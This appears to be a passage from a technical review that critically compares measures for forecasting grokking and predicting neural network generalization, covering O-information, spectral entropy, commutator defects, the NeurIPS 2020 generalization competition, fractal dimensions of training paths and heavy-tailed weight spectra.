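Human-rated difficulty is a sensible baseline, but the number of facts a person must combine to answer a question would be harder to beat. A researcher can count these by reading the question. For requests split across messages, the equivalent is the number of messages.

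## Forecasting sudden generalization

One of Riedl and Rosas's conjectures concerns grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues first described it in 2022, in small transformers learning arithmetic. The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums on a "clock" with 113 numbers. The network soon got all the training sums right but kept failing on the others. Then, around epoch 10,000, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

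Grokking is a good test of forecasting because the usual indicators give little warning. Training accuracy is already at 100%, whether or not a jump in test accuracy is coming. Test loss, normally the hardest baseline to beat, stayed flat for thousands of epochs while the network was developing the method it later used. A measure of the network's internals therefore has a real chance of improving the forecast. The networks are also small enough to train many times.

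The training settings already partly predict whether a run will generalize and when. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularization, and they took longer when weight decay was weak. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of steps needed falls as a power law as the share of the data used for training grows. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives the delay in a simple model from the initial weights, the strength of the signal, the regularization and the amount of data relative to the number of dimensions. A new measure is most useful if it can tell apart runs that share all these settings.

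### An early peak in synergy

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for a warning in O-information, which is negative when synergy dominates and positive when redundancy does. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 250 neurons on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the sums and five random seeds per setting. Their procedure was as follows:

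1. Record the activations of the hidden neurons on the data.
2. Group neurons with similar activations into 10 clusters.
3. Compute O-information for every subset of two or more clusters, which makes 1,013 subsets.
4. Take the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy.

With a weight decay of 0.1, synergy rose early in training, fell, rose again, and then declined as test accuracy improved. With a weight decay of 2, synergy went straight from the first rise to the final decline, and the network generalized sooner. Clauw and colleagues also trained networks with weight decays of 10 and 50. These networks never generalized, and their synergy stayed lower and had no early peak.

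They repeated the comparison without weight decay, scaling the initial weights by different factors while holding the overall weight norm constant. Networks with a factor of 8 had a synergy peak and generalized. At a factor of 1 and at a higher factor, synergy dropped quickly and never recovered. The paper gives the higher factor as 5 in one place and 50 in another.

Three of the seven settings led to generalization. In the weight-decay runs, any cut-off between 2 and 10 separates the successes from the failures perfectly, without any measurement of synergy. Clauw and colleagues present the early peak as a possible sign of grokking and ask for more models and statistical tests to verify it. They report no error rate for the forecast.

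The failed runs may also have been too easy to recognize. The standard form of their optimizer, AdamW, multiplies every weight at each step by 1 minus the learning rate times the weight decay. With their learning rate of 0.03, this factor is 0.94 for a weight decay of 2, but 0.7 for 10 and −0.5 for 50. At a weight decay of 50, each step halves every weight and flips its sign before the data have any effect. Networks trained like this may fit even the training sums poorly, in which case training accuracy would also identify them. A harder test would use networks that all memorize the training data but don't all go on to generalize.

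It is also unclear how much the measure adds to ordinary correlations. Clauw and colleagues estimate entropy with a Gaussian copula, which replaces each variable's values with their ranks, rescales these to a bell curve, and then uses only the correlations between pairs. This can detect synergy when one cluster follows the sum of two others, but it gives zero for XOR. They argue that pairwise measures can't capture the collective behaviour behind grokking. They mention an earlier study that tracked grokking with pairwise mutual information, but they do not compare their measure with that one.

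Finally, they tested whether the synergistic neurons mattered by training the most synergistic subnetwork from the early peak alone, with all other neurons set to zero. At a weight decay of 2, it grokked in fewer epochs than the full network. However, they acknowledge that the difference from the remaining neurons, trained the same way, was "not that large". Since the neurons could keep learning, the result may show only that a smaller network is enough for the task. Random subnetworks of the same size would be the natural control.

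### Which way should O-information move?

Riedl and Rosas predict that the hidden layer's O-information will switch from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy, and that penalizing this switch will delay the jump. They would count it as evidence against their prediction if O-information instead drifted smoothly alongside training accuracy.

The existing results suggest the opposite. Clauw and colleagues found that synergy fell and redundancy rose as their networks' test accuracy improved. But they examined only the most extreme subsets of neurons, and the O-information of the whole layer could behave differently.

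Pomarico and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote that study, computed O-information between a model's scores for three classes of image. It started out strongly negative, as expected with random weights. On clothing images, it jumped above zero when accuracy improved, which indicates that redundancy outweighed synergy. On satellite images, where the model overfitted, it rose but stayed negative, so synergy still dominated.

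The clothing model is a doubtful case of grokking because it never fitted its training data. Its training accuracy levelled off near 70%, and it got fewer than 10% of the bags in the test set right. Still, using O-information as a warning requires deciding in advance which units to measure and which sign to look for, and these studies don't agree on either.

### Ψ in networks that predict moving systems

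*Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Hardik Rajpal and Dan Goodman, uses a different task and a different measure. The network receives a moving point's position and must predict its position at the next step. Six systems of equations generate the motion. The network trains on three, including the chaotic Lorenz system, and the other three are held out. The researchers use a random rotation to turn each system's three coordinates into ten and add noise, so the network must find the simple motion behind a more complicated signal.

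The network has a reservoir of 500 recurrent units with fixed random connections. A trained bottleneck layer compresses their activity, and a linear readout makes the prediction. Without the bottleneck, the network fitted its training data but failed on new rotations and the held-out systems.

Rajpal and Goodman used Ψ to compare how well a three-number summary of the bottleneck predicts its own future with how well the 500 reservoir units, taken one at a time, predict that future. Over 100 epochs of training, Ψ fell to a minimum and then rose to its maximum, while prediction loss only fell. They identify Ψ's change from falling to rising with grokking, but they don't report a separate moment at which performance on new data suddenly improved. The result shows that Ψ contains information the loss curve doesn't, but it doesn't show that Ψ can forecast sudden generalization.

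To relate Ψ to performance, they split it into two components:

- *How well the summary predicts its own future.* Networks with a higher value had a lower prediction loss.
- *How well the single units predict that future, added together.* Once the first component was taken into account, networks with a higher value had a higher loss.

The first relationship is close to circular. The summary's next value depends on the next input, which is exactly what the network learns to predict. The researchers also assume that all variables are Gaussian, in which case the information about a single variable is

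I = −½ log₂(share of its variance left unexplained)

If a forecast leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, I is 1.66 bits, and if it leaves 1%, I is 3.32 bits. The first component of Ψ is thus the error in predicting the summary, rather than the next input, expressed in bits. A summary that barely changed would predict itself very well but be useless for the task. Training pushes the network away from such summaries, however, so one would expect a correlation with loss.

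The second component is more informative because the task does not require single units to be poor predictors. It suggests that networks perform better when they spread the information across many units.

Ψ itself is harder to interpret. It was higher on harder tasks, where loss was also higher, so a high value can accompany good or bad predictions. Rajpal and Goodman adjusted the components for how predictable each system is but did not include the difficulty setting as a separate term in their regression.

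Across all networks, the correlation between loss on new rotations of the training systems (the validation loss) and loss on the held-out systems was 0.336, but it fell to 0.028 once difficulty was fixed. Validation loss is therefore a weak baseline on this task, and Ψ could improve on it. But the ratio of the two losses was usually close to 1, so networks trained at the same difficulty may have differed too little for any measure to rank them. Ψ still needs to be tested as a predictor of held-out loss among networks at one level of difficulty.

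Rajpal and Goodman compared Ψ with a measure based on mutual information, the information bottleneck loss, and found that Ψ changed direction first. The comparison is not strong, because the bottleneck loss has the same problem as the information-plane studies. The summary is fully determined by the reservoir's activity, so the true mutual information between them is infinite.

### Measures derived from the learned algorithm

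Nanda and colleagues took the opposite approach to a general-purpose measure. They first worked out how a finished network adds:

1. It represents each number a as the angle 2πka/113 on a circle, for a few values of k, called key frequencies.
2. It combines the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), added up over the key frequencies. The score is highest for the correct answer.

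Their main network used five key frequencies. Removing any one of them from its outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. This is unusually good evidence that the description is right.

They then re-examined the training run with two new measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the key frequencies, and excluded loss is its loss on the training data when it can't use them. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was moving from memorized answers to the general method. The sudden improvement on test data came afterward, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorization.

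That is a lead of about 8,000 epochs, but only in hindsight, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict in advance when the jump will happen. They also note that the analysis took a lot of manual work and applies to one task.

In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a much simpler quantity for the same kind of task, the average distance between the network's internal vectors for consecutive numbers. It takes almost no computing, but by their account it changes almost exactly in step with test loss, so it gives no advance warning. Halving all the vectors would also halve this distance, so weight norm is a likely alternative explanation for changes in the distance. They also argue that the choice of training examples limits how high test accuracy can go. If so, a network could reach the right internal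 arrangement and still not reach 100% accuracy.

### Weight norm, compression and spectral entropy

The sum of squared weights in Nanda and colleagues' main network fell smoothly while the general method was forming, and then sharply during the jump. Plotting this sum requires no understanding of the algorithm. But a smooth decline doesn't indicate when the jump will come, and the sum doesn't always fall. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* that the weight norm of a similar transformer grew and then levelled off.

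In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues object to weight norm as a measure of complexity because a network whose weights all equal 10 is no more complex than one whose weights all equal 1. Instead, they simplify the weights as far as possible without changing the training loss by more than a set amount, compress the result, and use the file size as the measure. Complexity rose as networks memorized the training data and fell as they generalized. It stayed high in networks without regularization, which never generalized. The measure describes sudden generalization well, but it falls only as generalization happens. Before then it is high in both kinds of network, so a high value doesn't indicate which ones will generalize.

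Truong and colleagues tried to forecast the time left, and their study includes the most direct comparison with weight norm. Their measure, spectral entropy, describes how evenly the last hidden layer's activity is spread over its possible directions:

H̃ = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log d

where d is the number of directions and pₖ is the share of the variance along direction k. It is 1 if the activity varies equally in all directions and 0 if it varies along a single line.

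In ten runs on addition modulo 97, H̃ fell from about 0.78 to about 0.61 by the time of the jump, which came at step 14,360 on average. A clear drop preceded the jump by about 1,000 steps in every run. Truong and colleagues fitted the formula

steps left ≈ 245,000 × (H̃ − 0.609)^1.65

which gives about 13,300 steps at an H̃ of 0.78 and 4,700 at 0.70. The distance to the threshold explained 51% of the variation in the time left, compared with 7% for weight norm.

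The comparison leaves out the simplest predictor, the number of steps already taken. All ten runs used the same settings, and the reported confidence interval implies that their grokking times had a standard deviation of about 4,000 steps. With that much spread, a straight-line forecast from the step count alone would explain roughly 40 to 50% of the variation. Spectral entropy may therefore add very little to a forecast based on the step count.

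The reported error of about 3% in the predicted grokking step is also less impressive than it looks, because the forecast was made just before the jump. Guessing at that point that the jump was about to happen would have been off by only about 1%. For earlier forecasts, Truong and colleagues give a 95% interval of roughly 6,000 steps either way.

They also found similar drops when networks learned modular multiplication, modular subtraction and a puzzle about reordering five objects. On the reordering puzzle, their detector detected the drop before the jump in only five of ten runs. More seriously, spectral entropy also collapsed in simpler networks that had no attention and never grokked, so a drop alone is not enough to predict a jump.

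Their intervention provides better evidence. They blended 10% of another example's activity into each example's, which kept H̃ from collapsing. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, and by about 8,300 when they also forced the weight norm to follow its usual course, so a change in weight norm did not cause the delay. But blending also gives the final layer less accurate information, which could itself slow learning.

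### Signals in the loss curve and the gradients

Notsawo and colleagues made the earliest forecast, which also took the least compute. They noticed that networks that later generalized tended to have oscillating training loss early on. They trained transformers with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, measured the oscillations over the first 400 steps, and compared them with validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. Heatmaps of the two measurements look similar, but the main results include no error rate. Both maps have learning rate and weight decay as their axes, so the similarity doesn't show that oscillations predict generalization any better than those settings alone. High learning rates could also increase oscillation without producing generalization.

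*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) presents the most varied evidence. It uses the "commutator defect", which measures how much the order of two training updates matters. Two copies of the network start from the same weights. One is updated on batch A and then batch B, and the other on B and then A. The defect is the distance between their resulting weights, divided by the product of the sizes of their first updates.

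Xu trained transformers to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions and to count how deeply brackets are nested. The defect rose before generalization in 11 of the 12 command runs that grokked and in all 15 bracket runs. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, it rose 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. In slow runs on all three kinds of task, it rose when only 3 to 10% of the time to grokking had passed.

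A warning that early is useful for deciding whether to continue, but less so for timing. For the command task, Xu fitted the formula

lead time = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

For any run longer than about 39,000 steps, this gives a lead time longer than the run itself, so it can't hold for the slowest runs, one of which took about 115,000 steps. Xu's interventions are more persuasive. Changes that increased the defect made grokking about 32% faster on commands and 50% faster on brackets but had no effect on arithmetic. Suppressing the associated part of the gradient delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks.

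The measure closest to complexity science in spirit comes from the physics of earthquakes and avalanches. In Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, the starting point is the gradient, which specifies how training would change each weight. Wang links the weights in an artificial network, lets the largest 10% of gradient values spill over to their neighbours, and counts how many further spills follow. The exponent D describes how the largest avalanche grows with the number of weights N:

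largest avalanche ∝ N^D

D is about 1 for random gradients. It rose from 0.90 to 1.20 as the networks learned XOR. But XOR has only four input patterns, and the networks trained on all of them, so there was no delayed generalization to forecast.

Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, repeated the analysis on addition modulo 59, with a proper test set. This time D fell, from 1.12 before the jump to 0.92 after it. Wang interprets the opposite directions as attraction towards a shared critical point at D = 1. Anyone using D to forecast generalization on a new task would therefore have to know whether to expect a rise or a fall.

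A more basic obstacle to forecasting with D is that it has no value for a single run. It describes how avalanches grow with network size, so calculating it requires networks of several sizes. The crossing at 1 also appears only after each run's time axis has been rescaled by its own grokking epoch, which nobody knows beforehand. Wang reports that, without rescaling, D differed between networks that grokked and those that didn't 100 to 200 epochs before grokking. At epoch 100, it was about 1.02 for networks that grokked and 1.75 for those that didn't. But Wang sorted the runs into these groups by their eventual outcome, and some networks grokked as early as epoch 29, so the group that grokked may have included networks that had already generalized by epoch 100.

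### The forecasts compared

| Measure | What it forecasts | How early | Cost | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy peak (Clauw and colleagues) | Whether a run will generalize | Early in training, no figure given | Clustering and 1,013 subsets per check | 1 |
| Ψ (Rajpal and Goodman) | Prediction loss, no sudden jump | Turns while loss is still falling | Information estimates for 500 units per check | 1, with six systems |
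| Information bottleneck loss (Rajpal and Goodman) | Same as Ψ | Later than Ψ | Similar to Ψ | 1, with six systems |
| Weight norm (Truong and colleagues) | Time left, poorly | No reliable lead | Almost none | 1 |
| Spectral entropy (Truong and colleagues) | Time left | About 1,000 steps for the clear drop | Under 1% of training time | 4 |
| Loss oscillations (Notsawo and colleagues) | Whether a run will generalize | After 400 of 10,000 steps | Almost none | 2 |
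| Commutator defect (Xu) | That a jump is coming | 600 steps to 97% of the time to grokking | About 4–20% more computing | 3 families |
| Compressed size (DeMoss and colleagues) | Nothing in advance | Falls during the jump | Repeated simplification and compression | Small tasks such as modular arithmetic |
| Avalanche exponent D (Wang) | Which group of runs will generalize | 100–200 epochs | Gradients from networks of several sizes | 2, one without a test set |
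| Restricted and excluded loss (Nanda and colleagues) | Progress towards a known method | About 8,000 epochs, in hindsight | Manual analysis of the finished network | 1 |
| Distance between consecutive numbers (Gu and colleagues) | Current test loss | No lead | Almost none | Modular arithmetic |

The commutator defect has the best record among the measures that work on a single unfinished run, because it gave advance warning of generalization on three kinds of task and interventions on it changed when generalization occurred. There is much less evidence for synergy and Ψ. A fair comparison would train a few hundred networks with identical settings, close enough to the limit of generalization that some never generalize, and record every forecast at the same early step. The step count would then be the baseline for predicting when a network generalizes, and the overall success rate would be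 the baseline for predicting whether it does.

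## Large comparisons: predicting test performance and individual errors

Most of the grokking studies tested one new measure on the researchers' own networks. Comparing many measures on the same networks is more informative, because no measure then benefits from a favourable choice of task. The best-known comparison of this kind, a 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues, used a hypothetical depth measure to show that a measure can appear to predict well just by reflecting one training setting. The same can happen with the learning rate.

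### How a training setting can create a correlation

Suppose a researcher trains eight networks, four at each of two learning rates, and computes some score for each.

| Learning rate | Scores of the four networks | Their generalization gaps, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5%, 7%, 4%, 6% |
| 0.01 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9%, 11%, 8%, 10% |

Eight networks make 28 pairs. The network with the higher score has the larger gap in 22 pairs and the smaller gap in the other 6. Kendall's rank correlation is the difference between these counts divided by the number of pairs, so it is (22 − 6)/28, or 0.57.

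All of that correlation comes from the 16 pairs of networks with different learning rates. Of the 12 pairs with the same learning rate, the score ranks six correctly and six incorrectly. Ranking the networks by learning rate alone, and treating those with the same rate as tied, would also give a correlation of 0.57.

Mutual information shows the same thing. For a random pair of networks, knowing which has the higher score removes 0.25 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about which has the larger gap. If both have the same learning rate, it removes none.

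Jiang and colleagues used both kinds of calculation. They averaged rank correlations among networks that differed in a single setting. They also computed the mutual information between the rankings by score and by gap when one or two settings were already known, and kept the lowest value. The second check is stricter. When two networks differ only in learning rate, the score and the gap can still both change with it, and the first check limits this problem only by averaging over many settings.

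### More than 40 measures on the same networks

The main analysis used 2,187 classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs, one for each combination of seven settings with three options each. Training stopped when the loss reached 0.01, so that differences in training performance would help as little as possible in predicting the gap. Five repetitions and a further run on photographs of house numbers gave consistent results.

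In the table, a positive correlation means that networks with a higher value tended to have a larger gap. The last column gives the mutual information that remained in the strictest check, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Correlation, all networks | Correlation, one setting at a time | Information remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.054 |
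| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.024 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.033 |
| Low entropy of the outputs | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Small output margin | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| Weight norm | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 | 0.036 |
| True gap with random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.164 |

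A version of sharpness did best. It measures the smallest change to the weights that raises a network's training error to 10%, letting each weight move in proportion to its own size. The smaller the change, the sharper the network. When the networks being compared differed in only one setting, sharpness ranked them slightly better than a noisy version of the true gap between training and test performance did.

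Many measures based on norms failed. A layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch an input, and theorists had used it to prove upper bounds on the generalization gap. But networks with higher bounds had smaller gaps. Dropout may partly explain this, because raising the dropout rate usually shrank the gap but increased several norms. The bound still scores well in the last column because mutual information ignores the direction of a relationship. Much of that information was about depth, since it was 0.08 when depth was known and at least 0.20 when any other single setting was known.

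Weight norm did barely better than chance, so it is a weak baseline for a varied collection of networks. The layer-information measure of Kawaguchi and colleagues beat it, but that result is less impressive than it might seem. Sharpness would be a more demanding baseline.

### Does any measure hold up in every setting?

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) evaluated measures by their worst case, because averages can hide complete failures. The researchers compared pairs of setups that differed in one respect, such as having two layers or three, and trained ten networks with each setup. They used about 1.6 million comparisons to check how often each of 24 measures correctly predicted which setup had the larger generalization gap.

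Every measure gave the wrong answer every time for at least one pair of setups. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and norms did best on changes of learning rate. The effects of changing depth were much harder to predict, although a few measures related to sharpness were reliable for a good share of those changes.

Dziugaite and colleagues discarded pairs of networks whose generalization gaps differed by no more than random noise, which left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of width. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out such pairs, so some of their low scores for width may reflect differences too small for any measure to predict.

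Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why a measure can work in one setting and fail in another. Doubling all the classifier's weights doubles the weight norm but doesn't change its predictions. The norm can still be informative if the training algorithm always picks the smallest weights that separate the classes by a set margin, because it then reflects how far apart the classes are. Changing the weights in another way, such as by doubling them, removes this link.

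Rejecting a measure for a single failure among thousands of comparisons is harsh if an engineer only needs it to choose between similar networks, but reasonable if it is supposed to explain generalization.

### The 2020 competition

A public competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested whether measures would work on networks their inventors had never seen. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) set out the rules. Each team submitted a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, meant to be higher for networks with larger gaps. In the first phase, programs could take about five minutes per network on average. The organizers scored programs with the strict mutual-information check and chose the winner only by performance on hidden tasks.

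The competition used 550 networks, all with nearly perfect training accuracy, in eight tasks, four for development and four for the final. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) collects the scores, multiplied by 100, of the leading entries and of later methods.

| Method | Development tasks | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering × accuracy on blended images (winner) | 19.9 | 22.9 |
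| Margin, measured from blended examples (same team) | 31.6 | 13.9 |
| Margin, measured from altered images (same team) | 30.1 | 9.3 |
| Robustness to altered images (runner-up) | 39.0 | 10.2 |
| Margin with a different normalization (later) | 27.3 | 7.6 |
| Response to different amounts of blending (later) | 23.1 | 24.2 |

The winning measure, described in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020), is the product of two parts. The first is the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares how widely the activations for each class are scattered with how far apart the classes are. The second is based on whether the network still correctly classifies the average of two training images from the same class.

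The first part is close to the within-class variance that Sakamoto and Sato used to explain compression. The index was sensitive to the choice of layer. On the CIFAR-10 development task, it scored 1.8 on the first layer and 25.2 on a layer chosen with knowledge of the task. The winning combined measure was unreliable across tasks, scoring 0 on the CIFAR-10 task and 44.0 on a final task with photographs of flowers.

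The score for margins fell by more than half between the two phases. A margin is the distance from an example to the nearest point at which the network would change its answer, measured either in the image itself or in a hidden layer. Like noise-based estimates of layer information, hidden-layer margins can change when neighbouring layers are rescaled, even if the network's answers stay the same. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the margin by the spread of the layer's activations.

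The winning measure scored slightly higher on the final tasks than in development, while the runner-up's score fell by about three-quarters. Mouton repeats a figure of 41% for the winning team's drop in performance, but this probably compares different entries by that team.

Scores published after the competition are harder to trust, because the organizers released all the networks and researchers could tune their methods on the final tasks. Another method, which had this advantage, scored 50.9 on the development tasks by generating artificial test images and measuring the networks' accuracy on them. This is close to computing validation accuracy, and gives little evidence about which property of a network makes it generalize. The method's developers reported no scores for two of the final tasks, which had too few images to train the generator well.

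Mouton proposed measuring margins only along directions in which real images tend to vary. These margins predicted generalization better than ordinary margins in most cases and outperformed other recent measures on the competition's networks. The result is consistent with the earlier objection to the use of uniform noise in effective information.

One entrant, Alexiev (2020), tried an idea from complexity science. *Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure* estimates how intricate the boundary between classes is in the training data and in the network's answers, then compares the two. The best version scored 4.1 on the first development task and 2.0 on the second, while a simple measure of how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input scored 0.9 and 3.1. Alexiev describes the approach as "not competitive" with the best entries.

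### The fractal dimension of a training path

A more developed line of work measures the fractal dimension of the path a network takes during training. The path runs through a space with one dimension per weight, and each update moves the network to a new point in it. Birdal and Lou (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, reported that networks with more intricate paths, meaning paths of higher fractal dimension, tended to have larger generalization errors.

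They measured intricacy with persistent homology, a method for describing the shape of a set of points at every scale at once. The simplest version tracks clusters:

1. Record the weights at many moments late in training, and treat each record as a point.
2. Start with every point as its own cluster.
3. Gradually increase a distance threshold, and merge two clusters when the gap between them falls below it.
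4. Note the threshold at each merger.

These thresholds are the lengths of the links in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the points. Let E be their sum for n points. The dimension comes from how quickly E grows as one samples more points from the path:

E ∝ n^m, and dimension = 1 / (1 − m)

For example, linking points spread evenly along a line one metre long takes about one metre of links, however many points there are. E doesn't grow, so m is 0 and the dimension is 1. Points spread evenly over a square are about 1/√n apart, so linking n of them takes a total length of about √n. Then m is 1/2 and the dimension is 2.

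One can measure distance in two ways. Euclidean distance compares the weights directly. The loss-based version compares the network's losses at two moments, averaged over the training examples:

distance = average over examples of |loss at the first moment − loss at the second|

The theory says that, with high probability, the largest gap along the path is at most roughly

√[(dimension + information + log(1/ζ)) / n]

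Here n is the number of training examples, ζ is the probability that the bound fails, and the information term measures how strongly the path depends on the training data. That term could be large enough to make the dimension irrelevant. Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* that real training takes a finite number of steps, so its path is a finite set of points, which has a dimension of 0. Experimenters estimate a growth rate from those points, but the original bounds don't cover it.

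### What the dimension adds to the learning rate

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues tested both versions against simple alternatives in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024). They trained networks to convergence with six learning rates and six batch sizes, then recorded the next 5,000 updates. The table gives rank correlations with the generalization gap. The last column uses the learning rate divided by the batch size, which a researcher knows before training.

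| Task and network | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Weight norm | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, 5 layers | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| House prices, 7 layers | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Handwritten digits, 5 layers | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| Handwritten digits, 7 layers | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

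Weight norm had a stronger correlation than either dimension in every row. The sign of that correlation differs between house prices and image classification, so one would need to know which sign to expect before using the norm to make predictions. But the same norm was almost useless in the much more varied collection of Jiang and colleagues. When only the learning rate and batch size change, almost any measure that changes with them can look like an excellent predictor.

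Averaging over one setting at a time doesn't solve this problem. The ratio of learning rate to batch size measures nothing about the trained network, yet its averaged score was still −0.91 for the seven-layer digit networks and −0.94 for AlexNet.

Tan and colleagues therefore checked whether the dimension still predicted the gap once they accounted for the learning rate at each batch size. For the Euclidean version, the correlation often became too weak to distinguish from zero. The loss-based version kept more significant correlations, and Tan and colleagues suggest it may be the better measure. On the house-price data, however, seven of its eight significant correlations were negative, meaning that a higher dimension went with a smaller gap, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

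A second test, based on conditional mutual information, found no significant link between dimension and gap in 20 of 24 cases on handwritten digits. On house prices, it found a link in most cases, but the test doesn't measure the link's direction.

In the most telling experiment, Tan and colleagues deliberately made networks generalize badly by training them first on random labels, which they could only memorize, and then on the correct ones. These networks had larger generalization gaps than networks with an ordinary start. For AlexNet, both dimensions were correctly higher in the networks that generalized worse. For a five-layer digit network and a different CIFAR-10 network, both were lower, so using either dimension to choose between networks would have favored the worse ones.

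The dimensions also did not track the gap when Tan and colleagues varied a network's width. The Euclidean version instead tracked test accuracy, which fell and then rose again as the network grew. The researchers could not find a pattern that explained when the dimension would track the gap.

Andreeva and colleagues replaced the dimension with quantities that do apply to a finite path. One is the sum of the link lengths, each raised to a chosen power. In a simulated path shown in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026), a few long links make up most of this sum, so a path that stays in tight clusters scores low. Another is based on magnitude, which is roughly the number of points that are distinct at a given scale s. For two points at distance d it is

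magnitude = 2 / (1 + e^(−sd))

which rises from 1 when the points coincide to almost 2 when they are far apart.

In image transformers and graph neural networks, these measures correlated with the generalization gap better than the older dimensions did. They also come with proofs that apply to ordinary training algorithms. But the learning rate directly affects the distance between points on a training path, and the main comparison averages over one setting at a time. These measures still need the checks that Tan and colleagues applied to the older dimensions.

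### Power laws in the weights

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed a measure that needs neither training data nor a record of training. It uses only the final weights:

1. Take a layer's weight matrix W and compute the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW. These show how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input.
2. Plot how often eigenvalues of each size occur.
3. Fit a power law to the largest ones, so that their frequency is proportional to λ^(−α).
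4. Average α over the layers, sometimes giving more weight to layers with a large top eigenvalue.

A layer with random weights has few eigenvalues far above the rest. Training often produces a long tail of large ones, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Martin and Mahoney interpret a heavy tail as a sign that the layer has learned correlations at many scales, an idea they take from the physics of complex systems.

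In a 2021 study of hundreds of publicly available networks, measures based on α ranked well-trained networks within the same family better than norms did. They also helped to separate well-trained networks from poorly trained ones, which norms often failed to do. But published families usually consist of the same design in several sizes, and the larger versions are usually more accurate, so the number of layers or weights is an obvious baseline.

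Martin and Mahoney then analysed networks from the 2020 competition. Measures of the size of the weights predicted test performance well across all the networks but poorly among networks with the same architecture. The power-law exponent, α, followed changes in regularization within an architecture but ranked different architectures badly. These results are an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across a whole collection disappears or reverses within its groups. The exponent is therefore more useful for tuning one design than for choosing between designs.

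A later study by Yaoqing Yang and colleagues compared 28 measures on language tasks, using hundreds of transformers that differed in size, amount of training data and training settings. Measures based on heavy tails correlated with performance more strongly than the more popular alternatives. The power-law exponent has been tested more broadly than any other measure with roots in complexity science, and the results are mixed but encouraging.

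### The measures that never entered

No published comparison of this kind appears to include effective information, integrated information or transfer entropy. As described earlier, effective information requires counting too many joint states, causal Φ is zero for any feedforward classifier, and transfer entropy needs a time series. A program computing any of them would also have had to finish within the competition's time limit.

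Researchers could now test information measures that avoid these obstacles, because the competition's networks are public. They could compute layer information or O-information on all 550 networks and compare the results with sharpness, margins and the Davies–Bouldin index. Keeping the original split between development and final tasks would guard against tuning the measures to the final tasks.

### Flagging errors on single inputs

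Ranking whole networks doesn't show which answers are wrong. For language models, some researchers have looked for signs of false statements in the attention graph. Each token is a point in this graph, and the attention from one token to another is the strength of the link between them.

In 2025, Jakub Binkowski and colleagues summarized how the points in each attention head's graph are connected, using the eigenvalues of a matrix called the Laplacian. They trained a simple classifier on the largest eigenvalues to recognize false answers, and report that it detected them better than other attention-based methods did.

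The spectrum is less mysterious than it sounds. A token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so all the entries on one side of the matrix's diagonal are zero. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are just its diagonal entries. In this method, the entry for each token is

average attention it receives from itself and later tokens − attention it pays to itself

Suppose the second of three tokens gives 0.4 of its attention to itself and receives 0.3 of the third token's attention. Its eigenvalue is the average attention it receives minus the attention it gives itself, which is (0.4 + 0.3)/2 − 0.4, or −0.05. The method therefore measures how much attention each token continues to receive from later tokens, and the natural baseline is a classifier trained directly on the average attention each token receives.

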